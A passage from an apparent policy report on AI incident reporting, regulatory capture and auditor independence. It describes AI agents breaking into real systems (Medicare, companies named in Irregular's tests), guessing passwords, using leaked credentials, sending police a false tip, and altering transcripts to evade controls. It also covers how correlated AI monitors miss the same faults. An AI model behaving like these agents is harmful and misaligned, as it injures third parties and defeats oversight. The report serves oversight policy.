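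OpenAI then took another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff read the email about 36 hours after it arrived, and the prime minister's office did not hear about it for nine days. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach himself, SBS News reported in *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). On October 6 an OpenAI executive appeared before Australian lawmakers, and the company admitted it had botched its handling of the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

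OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay, but a government inbox that staff checked once a day made it longer. Governments could fix the inbox problem cheaply by giving developers one monitored address and requiring whoever receives a report to pass it on.

Google's case shows how much a contractor can know. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for developers, was running a hacking exercise in which Gemini had to retrieve information from a fictional company. The fictional company shared its name with a real one, and Gemini had internet access that it was not supposed to have. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used credentials it found in a public repository in the other two. It stopped once it identified the companies as real.

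OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had similar incidents in Irregular's tests. Irregular has confirmed that they all came from the same problem and that it told the developers in late July. The four companies disclosed their incidents separately over seven weeks, with Google last (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). In the meantime, the incidents looked like four companies independently losing control of their models, although the cause was largely one badly configured test environment.

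Requiring testing contractors to report incidents would have exposed the common cause sooner. A contractor may be reluctant to report its clients voluntarily, for the same reason an auditor may be reluctant to fail them. In this case, Irregular would also have been reporting its own mistake.

Anthropic disclosed incidents that it might well have been able to hide. Claude had been visiting randomly selected web pages to invent and perform tasks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) explains that Claude's instructions banned logging in and entering personal data, among other things, but "did not rule out form submissions". On July 18 Claude sent the police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the department told reporters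 it had flagged the tip as spam and never passed it on for investigation, so the chance that anyone would have traced it to Anthropic was presumably small.

So the formula can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic may value a reputation for candour, or its managers may have thought disclosure was right. It also filed for a public share offering that month, and a company that hides material problems from new investors takes on legal risks much larger than a $1 million fine.

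In the cases with clear dates, most of the delay came before the company knew about the incident. OpenAI took 55 days to notice the Medicare breach and another 29 to report it. Anthropic took about ten weeks to detect the false tip, then told the police within about two weeks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates one of the visa applications to May and the other 19 to August. If someone had caught the first one promptly, Anthropic could have changed the test before the model filed the rest.

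State reporting deadlines do little to make companies look for incidents, because they start only when a company discovers an incident or has reason to believe one occurred. They could discourage monitoring, since a company that watches its agents closely will find more incidents it has to report. Laws that require reporting also need to impose a separate duty to monitor, with penalties for companies that neglect it.

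These are also only the incidents that became public. GovAI found that the public had learned about recent cases only from independent researchers, AI companies, the companies that rogue agents had breached, and government evaluators, not from official reporting systems. Nobody can estimate p from the known cases without knowing how many others remain hidden.

### Incidents that did not count

California officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below the reporting threshold in SB 53, the state's AI safety law, according to Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). This is largely because the breach neither injured anyone nor did catastrophic harm, and the act requires one or the other unless a model has deceived its developer.

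The remaining possibility was deception, since someone could argue that OpenAI's agents deceived their developer by finding ways to communicate that the company had meant to prevent. But the act also requires evidence that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk, and a company could reasonably deny that an attack aimed at understanding a benchmark's scoring had done so.

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, has said that the narrower law was a mistake. His earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had died or been injured. These included incidents in which a model acted on its own in ways that no user had requested. The Hugging Face breach would have been more likely to qualify under SB 1047, though OpenAI could still have disputed that it increased the risk.

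OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). One possible reason is that a company that discloses alone looks worse than its competitors, but loses less by disclosing if they all have to. A wider duty to disclose can therefore lower R as well as raise H.

Although the breach fell below the threshold, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over it on November 16 under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unfair, unlawful and fraudulent business practices. *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Bonta wants civil penalties and a court order changing how OpenAI operates. He called the breach "entirely foreseeable" and accused OpenAI of misleading the public and failing to provide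 detailed information on dozens of other incidents.

Other developers could learn opposite lessons from this lawsuit. OpenAI disclosed the breach, published a technical report and let in outside investigators, and the state still sued, which suggests that candour is risky. But Bonta also complains about what OpenAI held back. The case could encourage reporting if the court punishes concealment more heavily than the breach itself. If the court punishes the breach more heavily, company lawyers will probably advise saying less next time.

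In Europe, the dispute is over whether the breach was a "serious incident". It arguably caused none of the harms listed in the AI Act, so the case for counting it relies on Commission guidance, which Fischer and Presta note is not binding. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but signing the code is voluntary.

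OpenAI notified the AI Office, so the disagreement has not yet had to go to court, but it could still affect whether other companies report. If H in the earlier example consisted entirely of legal penalties, and a company's lawyers saw a 50% chance that a court would consider the incident reportable, the expected cost of hiding it would fall from $4 million to $2 million. The safe harbour that cut R to $3 million would then no longer make reporting cheaper than hiding.

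American data breach laws provide some evidence on the effect of loopholes. In Kesari's study, closing the encryption loophole had the largest effect of any provision. Identity theft complaints fell by 11.46% according to Kesari, or 13.1% according to Wei and Heim. Complaints don't measure how many breaches companies had kept quiet, but the result suggests that the wording of an exemption can matter more than whether a regulator receives the reports.

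But Kesari's result for low-risk breaches suggests that an exemption may help if companies have to investigate before they can claim it, which the encryption exemption didn't require. An AI law could set the same condition for minor near misses, excusing a developer from a full report only after the developer has investigated and written down why the risk was low.

### What Cruise left out

A company can also file a report on time and leave out the worst part. Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, did this in 2023.

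On the night of October 2, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, then fled. The taxi braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the taxi pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet beneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

A 2021 Standing General Order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, at the time required companies to report serious crashes involving automated driving within one day and update the report ten days later. Cruise's first report and its ten-day update both left out the dragging.

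More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials on October 3, according to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise later hired to investigate. Staff planned to show the officials the full video instead of describing what happened. In some meetings, a poor internet connection interrupted the video, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Journalists saw a shorter version that ended before the car pulled over.

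California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issued the company's driverless permits, said it learned about the dragging from another government agency. It obtained the full video on October 13 and suspended the permits on October 24. The fines came much later:

- The California Public Utilities Commission fined Cruise $112,500 in June 2024.
- NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty that September for the incomplete crash reports.
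- In November 2024 Cruise admitted to the Justice Department that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a deal that postponed prosecution.

The fines came to about $2.1 million, but losing the permits was far more expensive. Cruise stopped its driverless operations nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and about a quarter of the staff lost their jobs. In December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the robotaxi business, General Motors stopped funding it. General Motors cited cost and competition, so the omission probably wasn't the only cause.

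The Cruise case suggests that the power to suspend a business can matter much more than a fine, but even that threat did not produce an honest report. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, and did not find that staff had set out to deceive officials. But Cruise was paying the firm, and the company later made a more damaging admission to prosecutors. If the firm was right, nobody at Cruise carefully compared R with p × H, so changing those values might not have helped.

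The omission came to light because several agencies compared what they knew. A scheme with only one recipient would lack this advantage. Sending the same report to two offices, as Illinois will, helps less than letting agencies obtain evidence separately and share it.

### How much goes unreported elsewhere

Measuring under-reporting requires a way to find incidents that doesn't depend on the reports. In a 2012 study, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services had doctors review the medical records of Medicare patients discharged from hospital in October 2008. The inspector general then asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting systems had recorded the cases of harm the doctors found. The systems had recorded only 14% of them.

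Fear of punishment does not seem to have been the main reason staff did not report. Hospital administrators said that staff had not regarded about 60% of the events as reportable. Another quarter were of a kind that staff normally reported but had not reported this time. A 2025 follow-up study of patients from October 2018 found that hospitals still missed about half of the harm.

Harm often goes unreported in other fields too. Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review of 37 studies found that reporting systems missed a median of 94% of harmful drug reactions. American employers must tell the government within 24 hours if a work injury puts a worker in hospital or causes the loss of a limb, but a former head of the workplace safety agency estimated that at least half of severe injuries went unreported. That estimate is an informed guess, whereas the hospital studies used medical records.

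The hospital result points to a problem that the formula leaves out. A company can't weigh the consequences of reporting an event that its staff never recognized as an incident. An engineer who sees an agent work around a restriction may treat it like any other software bug, fix the test environment and move on. A safe harbour would not help, because fear didn't keep the engineer from reporting. Clear examples of what to report would probably do more, and so would automated monitoring that doesn't depend on someone noticing.

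### Staff as a separate source

Employees sometimes know about an incident that their managers want to hide. If n employees know about it and each has an independent chance w of telling an outsider, then:

chance that somebody tells = 1 − (1 − w)^n

If 100 employees each have a 1% chance of reporting a problem, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is about 63%. A company that believed this estimate would see little point in hiding anything that many of its staff knew about. But at Cruise, more than 100 people knew that a car had dragged a pedestrian, and the department that issued the company's permits learned about the dragging from another agency. Colleagues don't decide independently, because they follow the same managers, and anyone at Cruise who had heard of the plan to show officials the full video might have assumed that the officials already knew.

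Employees also have personal reasons to stay silent. Those who tell a regulator about an incident may lose their jobs, their careers in a small industry and valuable shares, while those who don't usually face no penalty if it comes out. In May 2024, for instance, journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticize the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped those terms after the reports.

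California's SB 53 protects some staff who speak up. A frontier developer may not retaliate against a covered employee who tells the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a breach of the act, or about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and inform their directors at least quarterly.

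However, Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports criticism that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. Covered employees are now those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on a product team who stumbled on a problem might not qualify. This part of the law also uses the definition of catastrophic risk that excluded the Hugging Face breach, so it might not have protected even a safety researcher who disclosed that breach.

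The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports from companies and the public, is not on the list of protected recipients either. California's older whistleblower law fills some of these gaps by protecting any employee who tells a government agency about a suspected violation of the law, though it is less useful when the behaviour is alarming but legal.

Illinois has a broader general law. Since January 2025, its Whistleblower Act has protected employees who report what they believe in good faith to be a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, whether or not their job involves safety. This looks better suited to AI, because the first people to see an agent misbehave may be running an unrelated experiment. Employees must still trust the law enough to risk a lawsuit against a very wealthy employer.

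A reward would give staff a more direct reason to report. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. Copying that scheme would achieve little in California, because the maximum fine for a single violation of SB 53 is $1 million, which would not meet the threshold. Fines would have to be larger for a share of them to compensate someone for a lost career.

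The most obvious omission is contractors, whom an early version of SB 53 would have protected. The final act covers only employees. Irregular knew by late July that models from four developers had broken into real systems during its tests, but its staff would not have qualified as covered employees of any of those developers.

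## Do overseers stay willing to look and to act?

Even if a company reports an incident honestly, the body that receives the report may have reasons not to pursue it. Its staff may have come to share the industry's views, its leaders may expect blame for whatever they find, or it may have a second responsibility that depends on the industry's growth. Disasters in offshore drilling, nuclear power and aviation show how each of these problems can weaken an overseer, and how hard they are to fix afterwards.

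### Why an overseer might stop looking

In the classic account of regulatory capture, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. They can do this because each company has far more at stake in a rule than any one of the people it protects. Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI developers $200 million each and be worth $10 to each of 300 million people. The rule would provide $3 billion in benefits for $1 billion in costs, but every developer would have a reason to hire lobbyists to oppose it, while hardly anyone else would have a reason to write a letter supporting it.

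In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), the economist Jean Tirole modelled a supervisor who colludes with the party under supervision. The supervisor may find evidence that it can hide but cannot forge. In a simplified version, a supervisor who cares only about money hands the evidence over if:

W > k × G

- W is what the supervisor gains by reporting.
- G is what the company gains if the evidence stays hidden.
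- k is the share of G that the company can pass on to the supervisor.

Hiding a finding can be worth an enormous amount to a developer (G). The share of that amount that can reach an official (k) is usually small because outright bribes are rare in most regulators, but a company can still offer a future job or an easier working life. If G is $500 million and 0.2% of it could reach an official through a better-paid career, the temptation is worth $1 million. Few public bodies pay their staff extra for an unwelcome finding, so the reward for reporting one (W) may be close to zero.

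A conflicting mandate can have the same effect without any offer from the company. If an agency must also promote the industry, buy from it or collect revenue from it, strict safety decisions make its other job harder.

Overseers with no ties to the industry can still want to avoid blame. The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians often care more about avoiding blame than winning credit, because voters notice losses more than gains. An official who uncovers a problem may have to explain why nobody found it earlier. This is one reason regulators may avoid asking for incident reports, as Wei and Heim warned.

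It is often hard to tell whether an overseer avoided a problem or simply missed it. Raji and colleagues point out that the standards agency NIST tested face recognition software regularly for years, but measured differences between demographic groups only after an outside audit, Gender Shades, had drawn attention to the problem. NIST then found that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. Nobody has shown that NIST was avoiding bad news, but whatever the reason, the public went without this information for years.

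### Offshore drilling

From 1982 to 2010 the Minerals Management Service leased the American seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue, issued drilling permits and inspected rigs. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and released more than four million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, appointed by President Obama, concluded in 2011 that demand for lease revenue and industry pressure for quick permits had often pushed the Minerals Management Service (MMS) to put production ahead of safety. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* quotes the commission's finding that MMS had a "built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling".

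MMS had nevertheless proposed wider incident reporting requirements, but dropped them after the industry complained about the cost and the White House budget office agreed. As a result, companies had no legal duty to report near misses or uncontrolled releases of oil and gas. Graham and Reilly (2011), in *Testimony of Senator Bob Graham and the Honorable William Reilly*, compared the United States with Britain, Norway, Canada and Australia. The United States had the highest reported death rate in offshore drilling and the lowest reporting of injuries, which suggests that many injuries went unreported. A more independent MMS might still have lost the dispute over reporting, because the industry won the support of officials above the regulator.

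Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time* disputes part of the commission's explanation. MMS's revenue staff worked in Colorado and most of its drilling regulators in Louisiana, and the two groups struggled even to share data. Elected politicians had also lost interest in safety, so on this account MMS was doing roughly what they wanted. Between 1996 and 2009, MMS staff testified at 41 non-budget congressional hearings, only one of which dealt substantially with regulation, compared with 22 of 77 in the previous 14 years.

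Carrigan's evidence makes it less likely that revenue collection corrupted safety inspections. It is weaker evidence that leasing didn't corrupt them, because the same programme within the Minerals Management Service leased the seabed and regulated the drilling.

Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered MMS's break-up a month after the explosion, and by October 2011 leasing, safety and revenue each had their own bureau. Carrigan found that little changed in practice. Leasing and safety both stayed in the same New Orleans office and used the same computer system, and planners had identified 49 ways the two bureaus depended on each other.

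Congress's audit office, GAO, was also disappointed. Its *Oil and Gas Management* (2016) found that the safety bureau still used investigation procedures from before the disaster and had no criteria for deciding when to use warnings or fines. The bureau corrected these and other faults over the following years. Oil & Gas Journal's *GAO report finds BSEE leaders relied more on consultants than staff* reports that a GAO director thought the bureau had made much progress overall, mostly because of its regional employees.

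On July 10, 2026, the government merged the leasing and safety bureaus again and left revenue collection separate. The Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, the order creating the new body, argues that the split had duplicated work and that reviews of the disaster blamed companies' operational failures, not MMS's organization. The second claim is only partly right, because the commission traced most of the mistakes on the rig to BP and two contractors but also wanted safety regulation fully insulated from pressure to produce more oil.

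Former investigators have warned that merging the two offshore energy bureaus could harm safety (Stevenson 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). The administration has also proposed cutting the bureaus' staff by a combined 20% (Office of Rep. Huffman, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*).

The commission had asked Congress to put the separation into law. Congress did not, so one secretary could undo what another had ordered.

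### Nuclear power in Japan

Japan's nuclear regulator, NISA, was part of the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. After the meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, the Japanese parliament appointed an independent commission, NAIIC, which called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" that could and should have been foreseen. The commission blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, the company that ran the plant, according to DW's *Japan's 'man-made' disaster* (2012). Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* reports that the commission described NISA's relationship with TEPCO as regulatory capture.

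The commission found that the regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its power. Fear of blame may have contributed to their inaction, since ordering major safety work would have cast doubt on years of official assurances that the plants were safe.

Parliament passed a law in June 2012 to replace NISA with a new regulator, after amending the bill to make the regulator more independent (Eco-Business' *Fukushima disaster was man-made, investigation finds*). The Nuclear Regulation Authority sits outside the economy ministry, and the law restricts its staff from moving back to ministries that promote nuclear power. In November 2024 it refused a restart for the first time under the rules adopted after Fukushima, because there might be an active fault beneath the reactor, which is at Tsuruga.

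The Tsuruga decision is better evidence of independence than anything that followed the American split. But Japan's new regulator had an advantage over MMS's successors, because the country's reactors had shut down after the accident and could not restart without its approval. Delay therefore cost the companies money without leaving a dangerous plant running.

### Boeing's employees and the FAA

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A conflicting mandate is a less convincing explanation for what went wrong, because in 1996 Congress had largely removed the Federal Aviation Administration's duty to promote aviation.

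Congress requires the FAA to run a programme that delegates some certification work to manufacturers, according to Good Morning America. Boeing employees act on the FAA's behalf while Boeing pays them. Business Jet Traveler reports that in 2016 one of these employees raised a concern within Boeing about an aircraft but did not pass it on to the FAA. Boeing did not make adequate design changes.

The FAA's own experts sometimes objected, but its managers overruled them "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020), which covers the findings of an 18-month congressional investigation. The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", as well as Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of transparency.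 Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, but it describes the FAA's deference to Boeing in enough detail for others to check.

Congress responded in 2020 by giving the FAA more control over the Boeing employees who act on its behalf and barring Boeing from interfering with them, but it kept the delegation programme. An expert panel, whose findings the Senate Commerce Committee examined in 2024, concluded that Boeing had made retaliation against these employees harder but could still retaliate through pay and layoffs. Government evaluators stationed inside AI companies, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, would at least not be employed by the companies they evaluate.

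Some AI overseers would also have conflicting mandates. The three main bills in Congress would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, which exists largely to promote American business. The European Commission told its AI Office to encourage AI innovation as well as enforce the AI Act. A senior official of the Defense Department, which buys AI, is designing the federal reporting process. MMS and NISA began with similar arrangements, though this doesn't prove that the AI overseers will be lenient.

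### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

The enforcement of New York City's Local Law 144 is the best AI example so far of an overseer barely looking for violations. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that use certain automated hiring or promotion tools to commission a yearly independent audit for race and gender bias, publish the results and notify candidates.

The city let employers decide whether the law applied to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human decisions. Two companies could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each described its hiring process.

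*Null Compliance* (2024) examined compliance with the law five months after it took effect. The study's 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the required documents and found 18 audit reports (about 5%) and 13 notices to candidates (about 3%). Some of the other employers may not have used such tools, may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition, or may have notified candidates by email. Outsiders therefore can't count how many employers are breaking the law, an uncertainty the study calls "null compliance".

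The published audits may also give too favourable a picture. They report an impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate for one group ÷ selection rate for the most-selected group

If a tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American employment lawyers traditionally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Nearly all the audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results had good reasons to decide that the law didn't cover them or to keep the audit private. Local Law 144 does not ban biased tools, but publishing a bad result could help someone sue under federal law. The city's maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case could cost much more.

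The city relied on complaints to find violations. Job applicants could rarely complain, because they seldom knew whether an employer was using a tool the law covered. The study had identified no complaints by the time it was published.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the test calls about hiring tools that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department responsible. It also reports that the department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems when they reviewed the same 32.

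The department didn't consult the city technology experts available to it or use its own enforcement workbook. The simplest explanation is that nobody there gained much by looking harder. A low number of complaints may even have looked like success. There is no evidence that employers captured the department, and it has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

The laws on frontier AI avoid one of these mistakes because they rely on computing power and revenue, which are easier to verify than the weight an employer gives to a score. But developers still make the first judgment about whether an incident is serious enough to report, so a year without reports in California could mean either that there were no reportable incidents or that developers decided not to classify any as reportable.

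### Moving between overseers and developers

Few people understand frontier AI well enough to oversee it, and they change jobs often. Singer and colleagues disclosed in their Carnegie report on California's AI law that six of its 18 writers and advisers had new jobs by the time it came out in November 2026. Besides the moves to California's Office of Emergency Services, Anthropic and OpenAI mentioned earlier, two people had joined Coefficient Giving, a funder, and one had joined the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organization.

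These moves show how often an AI overseer may have to deal with former colleagues, or with a company where its own staff might later want to work. The list doesn't give reasons for the moves, and they aren't evidence that anyone shaped the report to suit a future employer.

Studies of finance suggest that the prospect of a future job can make overseers either more lenient or tougher. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that credit analysts gave more favourable ratings to companies that later hired them. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) found that government lawyers who later joined private law firms had generally pursued cases more aggressively, perhaps to show their skill. Toughness may impress employers in general, but it is less likely to impress the company under investigation, so the greatest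 danger is probably an official who hopes to join a particular developer while judging its conduct.

Movement between industry and regulators also gives overseers skills they need. California assigned incident reports to an emergency agency. Someone who has spent months studying the law should be much better at interpreting those reports than a recruit without that background. People who move the other way can explain to a developer what a useful report contains. Graham and Reilly noted that industries with complex technology often have few qualified experts. If joining a regulator meant giving up any later job in the industry, the best candidates might never apply.

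As with auditors, a narrow cooling-off rule would put off fewer officials than a broad one. The rule could require officials to step aside from a developer's cases as soon as they discuss a job there, then wait a year before joining it. So few officials would be involved that a government could afford to pay them while they waited. Somebody would also have to enforce the rule. Carrigan describes an investigation that found three senior MMS revenue employees had ignored such restrictions to help two retired colleagues get consulting work with the agency.

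### What might keep an overseer honest

| Remedy | Main pressure it reduces | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Separate safety agency | Conflicting mandates | Staff work as before, or a later government reverses the split |
| Levy on the industry | Budget cuts by politicians | Companies take their fees to a more lenient overseer |
| Fixed term for the director | Political interference | The government can still dismiss the director |
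| Cooling-off rule | Capture through future jobs | Experts stay away, or nobody enforces it |
| Second body that inspects the first | Unwillingness to look | Its plans leak, or the overseer ignores its findings |

MMS's experience shows why a levy is attractive. Its budget stayed flat or fell over twenty years while deepwater drilling boomed, and inspection fees covered only about 3% of the budget of the agency that immediately succeeded it. The commission wanted the industry to pay for its own regulation, as American telecommunications companies do, so that funding would grow with the regulator's workload and not depend on yearly political bargaining.

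A levy works badly if companies can choose their regulator. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a former American bank regulator, depended on fees from banks that could switch to a competing agency, and Washington Mutual alone supplied more than a tenth of its revenue. Washington Mutual collapsed in 2008, and Congress voted to abolish the regulator two years later. New York's levy on large AI developers is safer because developers operating there cannot avoid it by choosing another state's regulator.

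The commission also wanted the head of offshore safety to serve five or six years, so that the job would outlast a presidential term. A long term helps only if the law limits dismissal. Members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the nonprofit body that Congress created after Enron to police auditors, have five-year terms, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the PCAOB, still removed the PCAOB's chair in 2021.

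The PCAOB is the leading example of a body that inspects other inspectors. Every year it checks some of the audits done by the largest accounting firms. There is some evidence that this makes auditors more careful. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with others whose governments kept its inspectors out. The auditors it could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in a client's financial controls.

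The accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential plans showing which of its audits the PCAOB would inspect. The PCAOB had found serious deficiencies in about half of the KPMG audits it examined in 2014. In 2015 KPMG hired a PCAOB employee who brought inspection plans with him, and others leaked further plans until early 2017. One source was still working at the PCAOB while seeking a job at KPMG. KPMG staff used the plans to review some of the selected audits and improve the paperwork before the inspections. The scheme ended after a KPMG partner reported it. The firm dismissed those involved and in 2019 paid a $50 million penalty to settle SEC charges over the leak and cheating on internal training exams.

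Having a second body recheck a secret sample of AI audits works only while the sample stays secret. If that body rechecked every audit, there would be no list of selected audits to steal, but it would still have to protect the tests it planned to run.

A second body also needs different interests from the first. The Comptroller had no stake in making the city's enforcement look good, and GAO did not depend on oil production. Neither could force the agency it criticized to change, and the offshore safety bureau took years to carry out some of GAO's recommendations. But both found faults the overseers had failed to correct, without waiting for another disaster.

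State auditors in California, New York and Illinois could test the offices that receive AI incident reports, as the Comptroller did with phone calls. They could send test reports and measure how long it takes for someone competent to read them.

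## Can an auditor check evidence that the company controls?

An engineer who doubted an audit in Gujarat could visit the same factory and take another sample from the chimney. It is harder to recheck a developer's account of what an AI agent did in a past test, because the only evidence left is what the developer recorded and kept. If the developer also chooses which records to hand over, even an auditor with no financial conflict of interest may honestly approve a company that has hidden a serious problem.

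### Three kinds of independence

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading every audit of an AI agent from 0 to 3 on three questions: who controls the auditor, whether the auditor relies on the same models and tools as the agent, and who could have altered the evidence. The debate over who pays auditors is only about the first question. New York City's law on hiring algorithms also leaves the other two out of its definition of an independent auditor.

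| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's AI shares with the audited agent | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | The same model, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | Another team with the same managers | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but a different model version | Logs that the AI provider controls |
| 2 | An outside organization that the company pays | At most a cloud service | Logs that would reveal later changes |
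| 3 | A body that someone else appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No AI components | Logs from hardware that can prove which program wrote them |

An audit's overall score is the lowest of its three scores, because a company seeking an undeserved pass needs to exploit only one weakness. An audit by a regulator's own auditor would score 0 if the auditor used the developer's model to read an agent's description of its own behaviour. In Illinois, where developers choose and pay their auditors, an audit could score at most 2, and it would drop to 1 if the auditor relied on ordinary company logs.

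### When two checkers miss the same fault

Sharing a model matters because two checkers with the same blind spots are little better than one. Suppose a developer's AI system looks for faults and an auditor's AI system then looks again. The chance that both miss a fault is:

chance both miss = pA·pB + ρ√(pA(1−pA)pB(1−pB))

- pA is the chance that the developer's system misses the fault.
- pB is the chance that the auditor's system misses it.
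- ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if one system's misses say nothing about the other's, and 1 if both always miss the same faults.

If the developer's system and the auditor's system each miss 10% of faults, and their misses are independent, 1% of faults escape both (0.1 × 0.1). If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% escape both (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09). Out of 1,000 faults, the developer's system would miss 100. The auditor's system would catch 90 of those if its misses were independent, but only 45 at a correlation of 0.5. Testing the auditor's system alone would not reveal this difference, because it catches 90% of all faults in both cases.

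Hiring more auditors with the same weakness doesn't help much. The number of independent opinions that n equally correlated auditors provide is:

independent opinions = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

At a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand auditors provide fewer than two.

An AI auditor built on the developer's own model could plausibly make many of the same mistakes as the system it checks. Both learned from the same data, so a trick that fools one, such as instructions hidden in a document, may well fool the other. Models also tend to give higher ratings to text they would be likely to generate. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent judges. This implies a correlation of about 0.44 between judges, and judges from a single family would probably be more alike.

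Switching to another company's model may therefore reduce the problem without removing it. Some faults are hard for everybody to spot. In a much older experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program, written independently to the same specification, failed together far more often than they would have by chance.

The AI judges were scoring text, so none of this measures the correlation in real audits. Ghanem and Al-Bander call the comparison indicative and propose a study that would plant faults in audited systems to get better figures.

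Their calculations rely on assumed values. In the categories where it did worst, an outside firm using the developer's model family would find and report only 8.9% of the faults that the audited agent had missed. The developer's internal audit team would find and report 51.6% if it used different models and well-protected records. That comparison assumes the internal team reports 60% of what it finds. If it reported only 10%, its figure would fall to about 8.6%, slightly below the outside firm's. Given how many people at Cruise knew about the dragging, 60% may be optimistic.

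METR took no fee for investigating the Hugging Face breach, but its investigators relied heavily on an OpenAI model to read transcripts that OpenAI's agents had partly altered. METR called the AI agents it used to read the transcripts "often-unreliable".

### What each level of access allows an auditor to conclude

At the higher AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose, auditors would get more access to a model's internal workings and training process, and to the company's use of computing power, governance records and staff.

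| Level | What the auditor examines | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | One system for a limited time, relying heavily on information from the company | Whether that system meets the standard, if the company's information is right |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, covering risks across the company | How well the company as a whole manages risk, with less reliance on its statements |
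| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems and processes, with fewer assumptions | More confident conclusions about the whole company, though significant deception remains possible |
| AAL-4 | The same range, through continuous checks designed to withstand deception | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters |

An AAL-1 audit of a chatbot could support a claim about that chatbot, but it could not show that the developer had reported all its incidents or that a more capable model used only by staff was under control. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover internal use because a model can cause harm without reaching customers.

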